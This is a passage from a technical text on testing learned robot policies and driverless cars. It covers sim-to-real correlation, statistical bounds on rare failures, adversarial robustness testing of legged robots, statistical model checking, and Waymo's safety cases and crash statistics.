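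A simulator's developers usually choose the policies and tasks they validate it on, and its agreement with real results can fall when others test it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, with five newer policies on nine tasks, using 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated trials. The average r was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Each real success rate came from about 45 trials, so chance may have lowered all three figures, but it doesn't explain why SIMPLER did so much worse.

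In the same study, briefly training the policies on simulated data raised REALM's r to 0.88, probably because the policies adapted to simulated images. However, the tested policy is then not exactly the one that will run on the robot.

### Rankings, rates and rare failures

Simulators are now fairly good at ranking policies that differ a lot. Hickok tested five systems in simulation and on the real arm, using the same network weights for each system and the same 45 layouts of objects in both settings. The simulated results ranked all five in the same order as the real ones, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. The best system, an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code and handed the grasping to a learned policy. It succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and 64% on the real robot. The worst policy succeeded 24% of the time in simulation and 16% on the real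 robot.

Developers more often need to know whether this month's policy is slightly better than last month's, which is a harder test for simulation. Li and colleagues warn that when policies perform similarly, small amounts of noise can change r drastically. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), SIMPLER's ranking of five policies matched the real-robot ranking as well as a ranking with two of the ten pairs in the wrong order would.

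Absolute success rates are much less reliable. Every system in Hickok's comparison scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on real robots. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones in all but one case. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a dish-stacking task on which one policy succeeded in every real trial but only 34% of simulated ones. Across the three policies tested on that task, the correlation between simulated and real results was still 0.88, with no rank violations. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports simulated scores mostly within 0.10 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

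Whether simulated results are too high or too low may depend on where the policy trained. Hickok's learned policies trained only in simulation and did better there than on real robots. The Gemini Robotics policies learned from real robots, and the video model's predictions for them were too low. This fits the concern about shared errors, since each policy did best in the kind of environment it trained in. Other causes also contribute. Hickok blames many of the real failures on a plastic bin that was much lighter than its simulated copy and therefore easier to knock over.

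The same limit applies to safety. *MANIGUARD* found that simulation "predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is". The ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two policies, but anyone arguing that the risk is acceptable needs to know how unsafe the policy is.

Rare failures are even harder to predict, and a high correlation doesn't show that a simulator can predict them. None of these studies ran nearly enough real trials to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that learned models overlook failures. The team altered the actions in successful demonstrations (by opening the gripper too early, for example) and ran the altered versions to confirm which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model rated 79% of the confirmed failures as likely successes. A model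 that overrates every policy in this way could still rank the policies correctly.

After training on confirmed failures, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell to 30%, but the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In a test with a real arm, a similar fix cut the share of failures that looked like successes from 90% to 33%, which is still too high to rely on the model to find dangerous behaviour.

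Learned simulators can find some dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The Veo team edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and generated videos of what the policy would do. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and shut it on a pair of scissors. The team set up both scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things.

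These examples show that the failures are possible, but not how often they would occur. The Veo system also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and its videos lasted only eight seconds. Engineers should therefore confirm its predicted failures on hardware, and shouldn't treat a lack of predicted failures as proof of safety.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A developer can estimate a robot's real success rate by using a small number of paired trials to correct a biased simulator. Suppose a robot attempts a task from 100 random starting positions and succeeds in 60. Simulating the same 100 starts produces 75 successes, including all 60 real ones. The real robot therefore succeeds in 80% of the runs that succeed in simulation and in none of the runs that fail there. The developer then simulates 10,000 more random starts and finds a success rate of 70%, so the original 100 starts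 were slightly easier than average. A better estimate of the real rate is 0.8 × 70% = 56%.

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The general formula is

estimate = Y − c·(S − S_all)

Y is the average real outcome, S is the average simulated outcome for the same starts, and S_all is the average over the large set of simulated runs. In the example, this gives 0.60 − 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.56. The simulator's overestimate cancels out because it raises S and S_all equally.

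The best value of c is the covariance of the real and simulated outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. If simulation is so plentiful that S_all is practically exact, the variance of the estimate from n pairs is

(1 − r²) · (variance of one real outcome) / n

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of paired runs. With no simulation, the factor 1 − r² would be missing, so n paired trials do the work of n/(1 − r²) real trials alone.

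| Correlation between paired runs | Factor 1 − r² | 100 real trials do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 526 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 133 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |

This formula uses the correlation between single runs in simulation and on the real robot. The ranking studies' correlations can't be used in it because they compare the average success rates of whole policies. In Hickok's results, the correlation between the five systems' simulated and real success rates was 0.90. But of the 225 pairs of runs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot, which gives a correlation between single runs of about 0.46. At that correlation, 100 real trials combined with simulation are only as informative as 127 real trials alone.

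In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured how many real trials simulation could save when testing a real arm that picked up about 120 different objects. Their method saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between paired simulated and real scores was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third comparison, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials.

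The formula predicts larger savings, of 52% and 35%. Badithela and colleagues gave up some of the savings to get confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They also set c to 1 throughout instead of using its best value. To raise the correlation, they averaged the simulated score over many slightly different starting positions, because a single simulated run can succeed or fail by a few millimetres.

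Exact pairs of simulated and real trials aren't always available, for example when the real trials used an older version of the policy. *X4Val* (2026) instead trains a network to predict real results from whatever simulated and earlier data exist, and uses the network's predictions as the control variate. Whichever method a developer uses, the correction holds only for the policies and conditions they measured it on. *Physical AI* (2026) advises rechecking it when either changes.

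Combining simulated and real trials is of little help in predicting rare failures. If a robot fails once in a thousand attempts, 100 paired trials will usually include no real failures. The developer then can't tell whether the simulator's failures match the robot's, no matter how many simulations they run.

### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

Some failures are missing from simulations because nobody thought of their causes. Manufacturing Dive reports several from a panel of robotics executives. Ultra Robotics tested a box-sorting robot for a couple of weeks without problems. At the customer's site, its suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package. Fresh labels take a while to stick properly, and the labels in the laboratory had been on their boxes for two to four weeks.

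Fauna Robotics used reinforcement learning to teach its robot to get up off the ground. The policy worked on most floors but had trouble in an office with an unusually rough, high-friction carpet, so the company bought a variety of carpets for its own office. At a Standard Bots customer's site, an acidic compound unexpectedly ate through the seals that protected the robot.

The simulator already modeled friction, so training on a wider range of values might have prevented the carpet failure. To reproduce the label failure, the simulator would have needed a new variable for the strength of fresh glue, which a better physics engine or more random runs would not have supplied. Physical trials in the laboratory also missed the label problem, so this is a weakness of any testing away from the customer's site, whether in simulation or not.

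Engineers can add a failure to the simulator after it happens, but failures that involve contact are harder to add. *Physical AI* describes a robot that fails to open a drawer at a customer's site. Engineers rebuild the scene from the robot's logs and a scan, yet the simulated robot opens the drawer easily. They have to work out how the real drawer resists, vary the simulated resistance around what they find, and retrain the policy. They then test the new policy on real drawers it has not been tried on before, at that site and elsewhere, in case it has learned to open only the one that stuck.

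## How much testing is enough

The number of tests a robot needs to pass depends mostly on how rare its failures must be. Developers can show that a robot seldom drops a box by running a few hundred trials without a failure, but they can't practically run enough trials to show that it would injure someone only once in a billion hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If this probability is below 5% for some value of p, the tester rules that value out, because such a robot would rarely produce a clean record. The largest p that remains satisfies

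(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about

p = 3/n

The rule of three approximates the exact bound given earlier, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in less than 0.3% of runs.

Each failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the bound after a long series of n trials is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two. A short series gives only a very rough estimate. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%.

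The same rule works for hours of operation. The table assumes that the robots run day and night without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | With 10 robots | With 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 34,000 years | 34 years |

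### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the rule for one failure.

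Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it, because there must be deaths to count. The random error in a count of x events is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. An estimate within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5% safer takes 215 billion. Less serious events take fewer miles to test. If the cars had no crashes, 1.6 million miles would be enough to show that they crash no more often than human drivers do.

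Fleets have grown since 2016. At Kalra and Paddock's assumed pace, the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November 2026 recalls would cover 275 million miles in under four months and 8.8 billion in nine years. But a fleet of that size is already carrying passengers. Its record can confirm or overturn the company's decision to deploy, but it wasn't available when the company made that decision.

### Failures too rare to test for

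*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a more general conclusion. Its example is flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that could reliably distinguish this software from software ten times worse would have to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average.

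Butler and Finelli also examined several ways round the problem, including "reliability growth" models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix the bugs they find. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running time. Each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to appear. A company that retrains its robot after every fall can expect the same slowdown.

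Redundancy helps only if the copies fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data may well share failures too. Testing can't rule out shared failures that are very rare, because one that occurs once in ten million hours would take, on average, over a thousand years to appear on one system.

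Faster testing looks more promising now than it did in 1993. Ten thousand computers running a simulator as fast as the one Hwangbo's team built for ANYmal could simulate three billion hours in 12.5 days. That would establish the simulated robot's failure rate, but not the real robot's.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that a tester has no prior view of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability of another S clean hours is

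T / (T + S)

A robot that has run 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of completing another 1,000. For a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour shift, it needs about 10,000 hours without a failure. Testing can support predictions about periods much shorter than the test, but safety requirements for aircraft and cars concern periods far longer than any test.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

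The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If only ten of 1,000 clean runs took place at night, those ten alone are compatible with a nighttime failure rate of up to 26%. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. The trials must also be independent, and a thousand grasps of one mug on one afternoon are much closer to one trial than to a thousand.

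*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a robot's behaviour in random tests can differ from its worst case. The team began with a simple policy that made a simulated ANYmal walk forward at 0.4 m/s without cameras. Four standard tests pushed its body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, using constant pushes, randomly changing pushes, maximum-strength pushes, and short impacts. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The team then trained a second neural network, an adversary, to choose the pushes within the same force limit, and it made the robot fall every time.

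These results are consistent. The clean trials showed that random pushes rarely topple the robot, but the adversary used the robot's posture to time its pushes, and random pushes are well timed only by chance. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but the adversary still toppled it.

People found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to about the speed of a human hand. A company that relies on its engineers to find weaknesses by shoving the robot will probably miss ones like this.

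The team also attacked a much stronger policy, which had walked through tunnels and caves in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American government competition. The adversary could change the walking commands by up to 0.5 m/s, shift the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees, and apply up to 15 newtons to its feet. It could not topple the robot with only one kind of interference, but it could with any two.

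On the real ANYmal, the team used only the commands and the tilt errors, because it couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the team stopped the run before it hit the ground. With errors limited to 2 degrees, it stayed up. Both results matched the simulation. Errors of this size are realistic, since motion capture showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. The sequence may be unusual, though. The policy rarely fails in the field, so harmful combinations of commands and errors are presumably rare, but the experiment doesn't show how rare.

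Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy, using the adversary instead of random disturbances in about 5% of simulated runs. With the retrained policy, a new adversary could not topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed its walking commands about as accurately as before.

Retraining repairs only the weaknesses that the search has found. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the simple policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled it from one side, and after retraining, a second adversary toppled it from the other. They acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. The method also toppled a model predictive controller in simulation, so developers of classical controllers have the same reason to use it.

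### Searching for failures

In engineering, falsification means deliberately searching for failures. The search needs a score for how close each run came to failing, because the result "did not fall" doesn't show what to try next. For the one-number machine with the limited motor, the score can be how much the distance to the target shrinks in the first step, which is 0.7 − 0.2x from a start x above 1. This is 0.3 at x = 2 and 0.1 at x = 3, so a search that keeps lowering the score soon reaches x = 3.5, where the controller fails. With dozens of state variables, random starts could miss such an edge for a very long time.

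An adversarial search can miss falls if the adversary is rewarded for the wrong thing. When Shi and colleagues rewarded their adversary only for lowering the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but did not topple it. The successful version was penalized for every step the robot stayed up and given extra reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. The team also had to keep the adversary's output smooth, because otherwise it learned to switch violently between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

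Falsification finds failures but doesn't give their frequency. Importance sampling can supply the frequency if the tester knows how common each test condition is in use. Suppose a warehouse robot meets a wet floor on one run in 1,000, falls on 2% of those runs, and never falls on a dry floor. Its true failure rate is one in 50,000. Testers wet the floor for half of 1,000 trials and see ten falls. The raw rate of 1% is 500 times too high, so they multiply each fall by a weight:

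weight = probability of the condition in use / probability of the condition in the test

For a wet floor, the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The corrected rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, which is one in 50,000 again. Ordinary testing would need about 500,000 runs to produce ten falls.

The estimate depends heavily on the weights. If wet floors are ten times as common as assumed, the robot falls ten times as often as estimated. A single fall on a dry floor would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Conditions that the testers never try add nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that researchers have used importance sampling to test complete driving systems, but that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated model.

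Weights are especially unreliable for long sequences such as the attacks on ANYmal, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at every step. If a tester overestimates each step's weight by 10%, the weight of a 50-step sequence will be too large by a factor of about 117. An adversary that topples a robot in a second and a half is therefore very good evidence that the controller has a weakness, but it is poor evidence of how often the controller will fail.

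Another method, called splitting, estimates the rate of a rare event in stages. Suppose the robot tilts past 10 degrees in one of every 100 simulated runs. The tester saves the simulator's state at those moments and restarts many runs from there, and in one of every 100 the robot tilts past 20 degrees. If one in 100 of the runs restarted from that point ends in a fall, the overall rate is one in a million, which the tester has found with thousands of runs instead of millions. This works only in a simulator, since nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same state, and it fails if the robot usually falls without passing through the chosen stages.

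### What "verified" means in statistical model checking

Some researchers call a policy verified after a long series of simulated runs without a failure. Their method, statistical model checking, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. The tester chooses a tolerated failure probability ε and a confidence level 1 − δ, then runs the policy in randomly drawn scenarios. If enough consecutive runs are failure-free, the failure probability is at most ε with that confidence. For ε = δ = 1%, the simplest version needs 459 failure-free runs, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

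*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this test with training. An algorithm tries many small random changes to the policy's network and adjusts it towards those that score best. The test then searches for scenarios in which the policy breaks a safety limit or scores below a promised minimum. Any scenarios it finds join the training set, and the cycle repeats until the policy passes. Repeated attempts give a bad policy more chances to pass by luck, but the final policy had to complete well over 1,000 runs without a failure. A policy that fails 1% of the time would manage that less than once in 20,000 attempts.

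The same test is useful for checking published work. Only six of 25 ready-made policies for four simulated walking robots passed it, even though the team checked only for safety violations, not performance.

Unlike the Lyapunov proofs described earlier, statistical model checking doesn't get harder as the robot gets more complicated. A series of 459 runs without a failure supports the same claim for a humanoid as for a pendulum, but that claim is much weaker than what a Lyapunov proof establishes. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci write that their simulated humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", yet their certificate allows it to fall from up to 1% of randomly drawn starts. The certificate also covers only runs of a fixed length under the simulator's physics and disturbances.

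Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested such policies on a real cart-pole and a real drone with twelve state variables. They started from a region in which a linear controller has a Lyapunov proof and enlarged it step by step, retraining and retesting the neural policy each time. By volume, the final regions were 6 times as large for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the drone, but both were on average about 57% wider in each direction. The drone's volume grew more because its region has more dimensions.

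On the real drone, the version trained with sensor and motor noise flew more accurately than the linear controller, which failed when a large fan blew on the drone. Drones are a fair test of the idea because the linear controller's proof assumed a model that the real drone didn't match. In the cart-pole experiments, however, a policy from the first stage of training failed to balance the real pole even though it had passed verification for the smaller region, while its counterpart trained with noise succeeded.

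### Evidence after retraining

Developers change their policies often, and it isn't obvious whether the old network's test record applies to a retrained one. In both statistical model checking studies, a retrained policy has to pass the tests again from scratch. If a company runs 1,000 robots nonstop, updates them every month, and each version has to start over, each version collects about 730,000 hours. By the rule of three, a month without failures can only rule out failure rates above about four per million hours, however many years the company has been operating.

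Comparing the two versions seems like a cheaper option, but the arithmetic is discouraging. The new policy can fail in scenarios where the old one failed and in scenarios where the old one succeeded, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new failures where the old policy succeeded

Suppose the old policy has a proven record of one failure in a million runs, and the tester runs both versions through 10,000 identical scenarios without finding a new failure. The rate of new failures could still be as high as 3/10,000, which is 300 times the old rate. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million comparisons, as many runs as a policy with no history would need.

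An engineer can avoid this by arguing that the update made the policy no worse. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical work that uses such assumptions to carry earlier evidence forward. The assumption is hard to defend for a neural network, because retraining usually alters all its weights and can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

A more convincing approach is to limit what the update can change. If a robot uses a new network only on stairs and keeps the old one everywhere else, its record on flat floors still applies in full, as long as it recognises stairs reliably. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, finds that changes are easier to audit when they are made outside the main network's weights. It adds that robot safety standards are written for fixed behaviour and give no clear way to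 recertify a machine that changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that a vehicle's safety case should cover future releases from the start. This at least obliges the company to say beforehand what evidence an update will need.

### Prior knowledge and staged deployment

Engineers reply that they never judge a robot by its test record alone, because they also know its design, its components and the history of similar machines. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains a cautious way to include this knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the probability distribution least favourable to the robot that is consistent with those beliefs.

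Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a robot practically never fails in some dangerous way, and has no view about the other 10%. In the least favourable case, that 10% lies just above the failure rate b that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − b)^n)

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a controller's failure rate is below b can reach 95% confidence after n = 0.75/b hours of failure-free testing, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, 10,000 robots would still need to run for more than eight years. An assessor who started out 95% sure wouldn't need any tests, so the conclusion may rest mostly on an untested belief. Even 90% is a lot to assume for a learned policy, because its behavior is hard to predict from its design. A proven safety layer would give the assessor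 a better reason for that confidence.

The other common reply is that deployment can supply the missing evidence if it starts small. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment lasts only as long as the clean record so far can support.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has run for 100,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. If it does, the next stage can be slightly longer at the same risk. About 69 such stages would double the fleet's record, but the chance of completing them all without a failure is 50%, the same as if the company had released every robot at once and run them for the same total hours. Staging can still limit the harm, because the company can stop after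 the first failure, when few robots are in use, and can choose places where that failure will do little harm.

A company that stages its deployment also has to recognise failures. Suppose a monitor makes a driverless car brake when it predicts danger. If the log records only that the monitor made a mistake, an assessor can't tell a needless stop from a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad find that even a cautious reading of such logs can dangerously overstate how good the monitor is. When the car stops safely, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking to find out whether the stop was necessary.

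## How driverless vehicles are cleared for the road

Driverless taxis are the largest case so far of releasing a learned system in stages, without a proof, and tracking the results. Waymo's cars rely heavily on neural networks, and the company cleared them for the road with simulation, track tests and road data. It documented one release in unusual detail, from 2022, when it was starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix after two years of offering rides to the public in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona.

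### One release, step by step

The engineers first defined the operating domain, the places and conditions in which the car may drive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the new domain with the old one. The new domain had a speed limit of 30 mph instead of 45 and no longer included roundabouts or tunnels, but it added light-rail tracks that the cars had to cross. Waymo's test cars also encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there. The engineers therefore removed some test scenarios and added others, such as a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

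Next, Waymo set twelve acceptance criteria. According to Favarò and colleagues, it fixes the targets before each evaluation, and its safety board approves both the targets and the release. Some criteria concern results, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, while others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished analysing every listed hazard. One covers cars that block traffic. The board weighs the criteria by judgement, and none automatically outranks the rest, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

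In much of the testing, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and simulate how it would have driven. They do the same when a safety driver takes over on the road, to find out whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is an early example of this method.

Real near-collisions are too rare to supply enough tests, so Waymo's staff act them out on a closed track at safe distances. Engineers then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the recording until the car has to brake or swerve urgently. They build the most dangerous scenes, such as those at high speed, entirely in software. The simulator doesn't run in real time, so it delays each part of the driving software by about as long as that part takes on the car when the software is running slowly.

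To pass, the car had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive, sober driver. The model's reaction time has the form

reaction time = a + b × (time the danger takes to become clear)

Waymo fitted the model to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road, which makes it a demanding standard because nobody pays attention all the time. It uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the test stricter. At 30 mph, cutting *a* by 0.2 seconds gives the model driver another 2.7 metres in which to stop. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever has the best outcome, while real drivers have to choose before they know the outcome. In simulations of real fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when someone else caused the conflict.

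The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation used over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. The car had to match the model driver within each group, on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars couldn't offset bad ones with cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but don't say by how much. The test covers only conflicts that someone else starts and leaves out sensor failures. It also doesn't account for how common each scenario is, so it can't be used to predict a crash rate.

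The team then used test drives with safety drivers to check how complete the scenario library was. They reviewed 419 events in which the driver had taken over and, in simulation, the car went on to collide after another road user's surprising move. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of these events (25%). Many of the missing scenarios involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. The team added them, but a gap that large in a library meant to be representative suggests that others remained.

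Waymo removes specialists from its cars and admits riders in stages. In July 2026 it announced that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist on board, at first carrying only employees. In Houston it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August. A new vehicle model starts again with a specialist on board. The safety board can also cap the total mileage for each software release and divide it among cities.

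### Checking the simulator

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the simulator. Before each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track, with the same software and with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. These criteria allow the simulated car to brake later than the real one because that error makes the simulated test harder to pass.

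This check is sensible but limited. It compares total collisions, so the simulator could miss one real collision, predict another that didn't happen, and still pass. Even if all 70 outcomes matched, the simulator could still be wrong in about 4% of such scenarios, by the rule of three. The check also leaves out conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios, because the cars can't safely hit other vehicles on the track. Kusano and colleagues ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%. The results are therefore repeatable, but they could contain the same error every time.

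Waymo has since added a learned simulator, a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera images and the depth measurements of the car's laser scanners (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as the car's sensors would record it. They can also rerun a real drive with a different decision, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because the recording lacks views from there.

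The announcement gives no figures for how well the model's outcomes match real ones, and realistic images are weak evidence that they do. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compared two driving world models and found that the one with the better-looking video was worse at responding correctly to the car's actions. The paper proposes five levels of checks that a learned simulator should pass before anyone uses its results as safety evidence.

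Generating a hazard also doesn't ensure that the car can handle it. Waymo's examples of generated hazards in February 2026 included a flooded street, and in April one of its cars drove into a flooded road.

### Safety cases

A safety case connects all this evidence to the conclusion that the car is safe enough. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with an argument and evidence. It should also list defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the argument if true. The illustrative fragment below uses the 2022 tests.

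| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In San Francisco, the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind double-parked trucks at least as well as an attentive driver |
| Argument | The test scenes are representative, and the simulator doesn't make them easier than they are |
| Evidence | Simulated results against the model driver, repeats on the track, and a review of events from road tests |
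| Defeaters | Road tests turn up scenes that the library lacks; the car hits a dummy on the track that it avoids in simulation; the model driver is slower than attentive people; the software has changed since the test |

The first defeater was partly true in 2022, because the library lacked a quarter of the reviewed events. Adding those events doesn't fully restore the argument. The company would also need to review a fresh set of road events and find that few were missing from the library.

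Developers of driverless vehicles who follow UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists topics that the case must address, but sets no required number of miles or maximum crash rate. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the outline of its own case. Its top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims are that the trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The fail-safe claim, for example, covers what a truck does when a part breaks. The public outline omits most of the evidence, so readers can look for missing topics but can't judge whether the trucks are safe.

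According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's safety case rests on a less direct argument, that the company's release process, applied consistently, will produce acceptably safe cars. Safety experts who don't run the tests write the case, and a separate internal reviewer checks it for bias. That separation helps, but the writers and the reviewer all work for the company that wants to release the car.

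Part of the case for clearing a driverless vehicle concerns its hardware. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes duplicate steering and braking motors and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. The second computer resembles the backup controller in a safety layer, but it responds to broken hardware rather than to a bad driving decision.

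### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the 95% intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
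|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, including those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, compared with 169 for human drivers.

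The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would have understated the human rate by a factor of 1.8 and made Waymo look worse by comparison.

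Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They did not correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo. They also couldn't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

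Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study, so it isn't fully independent.

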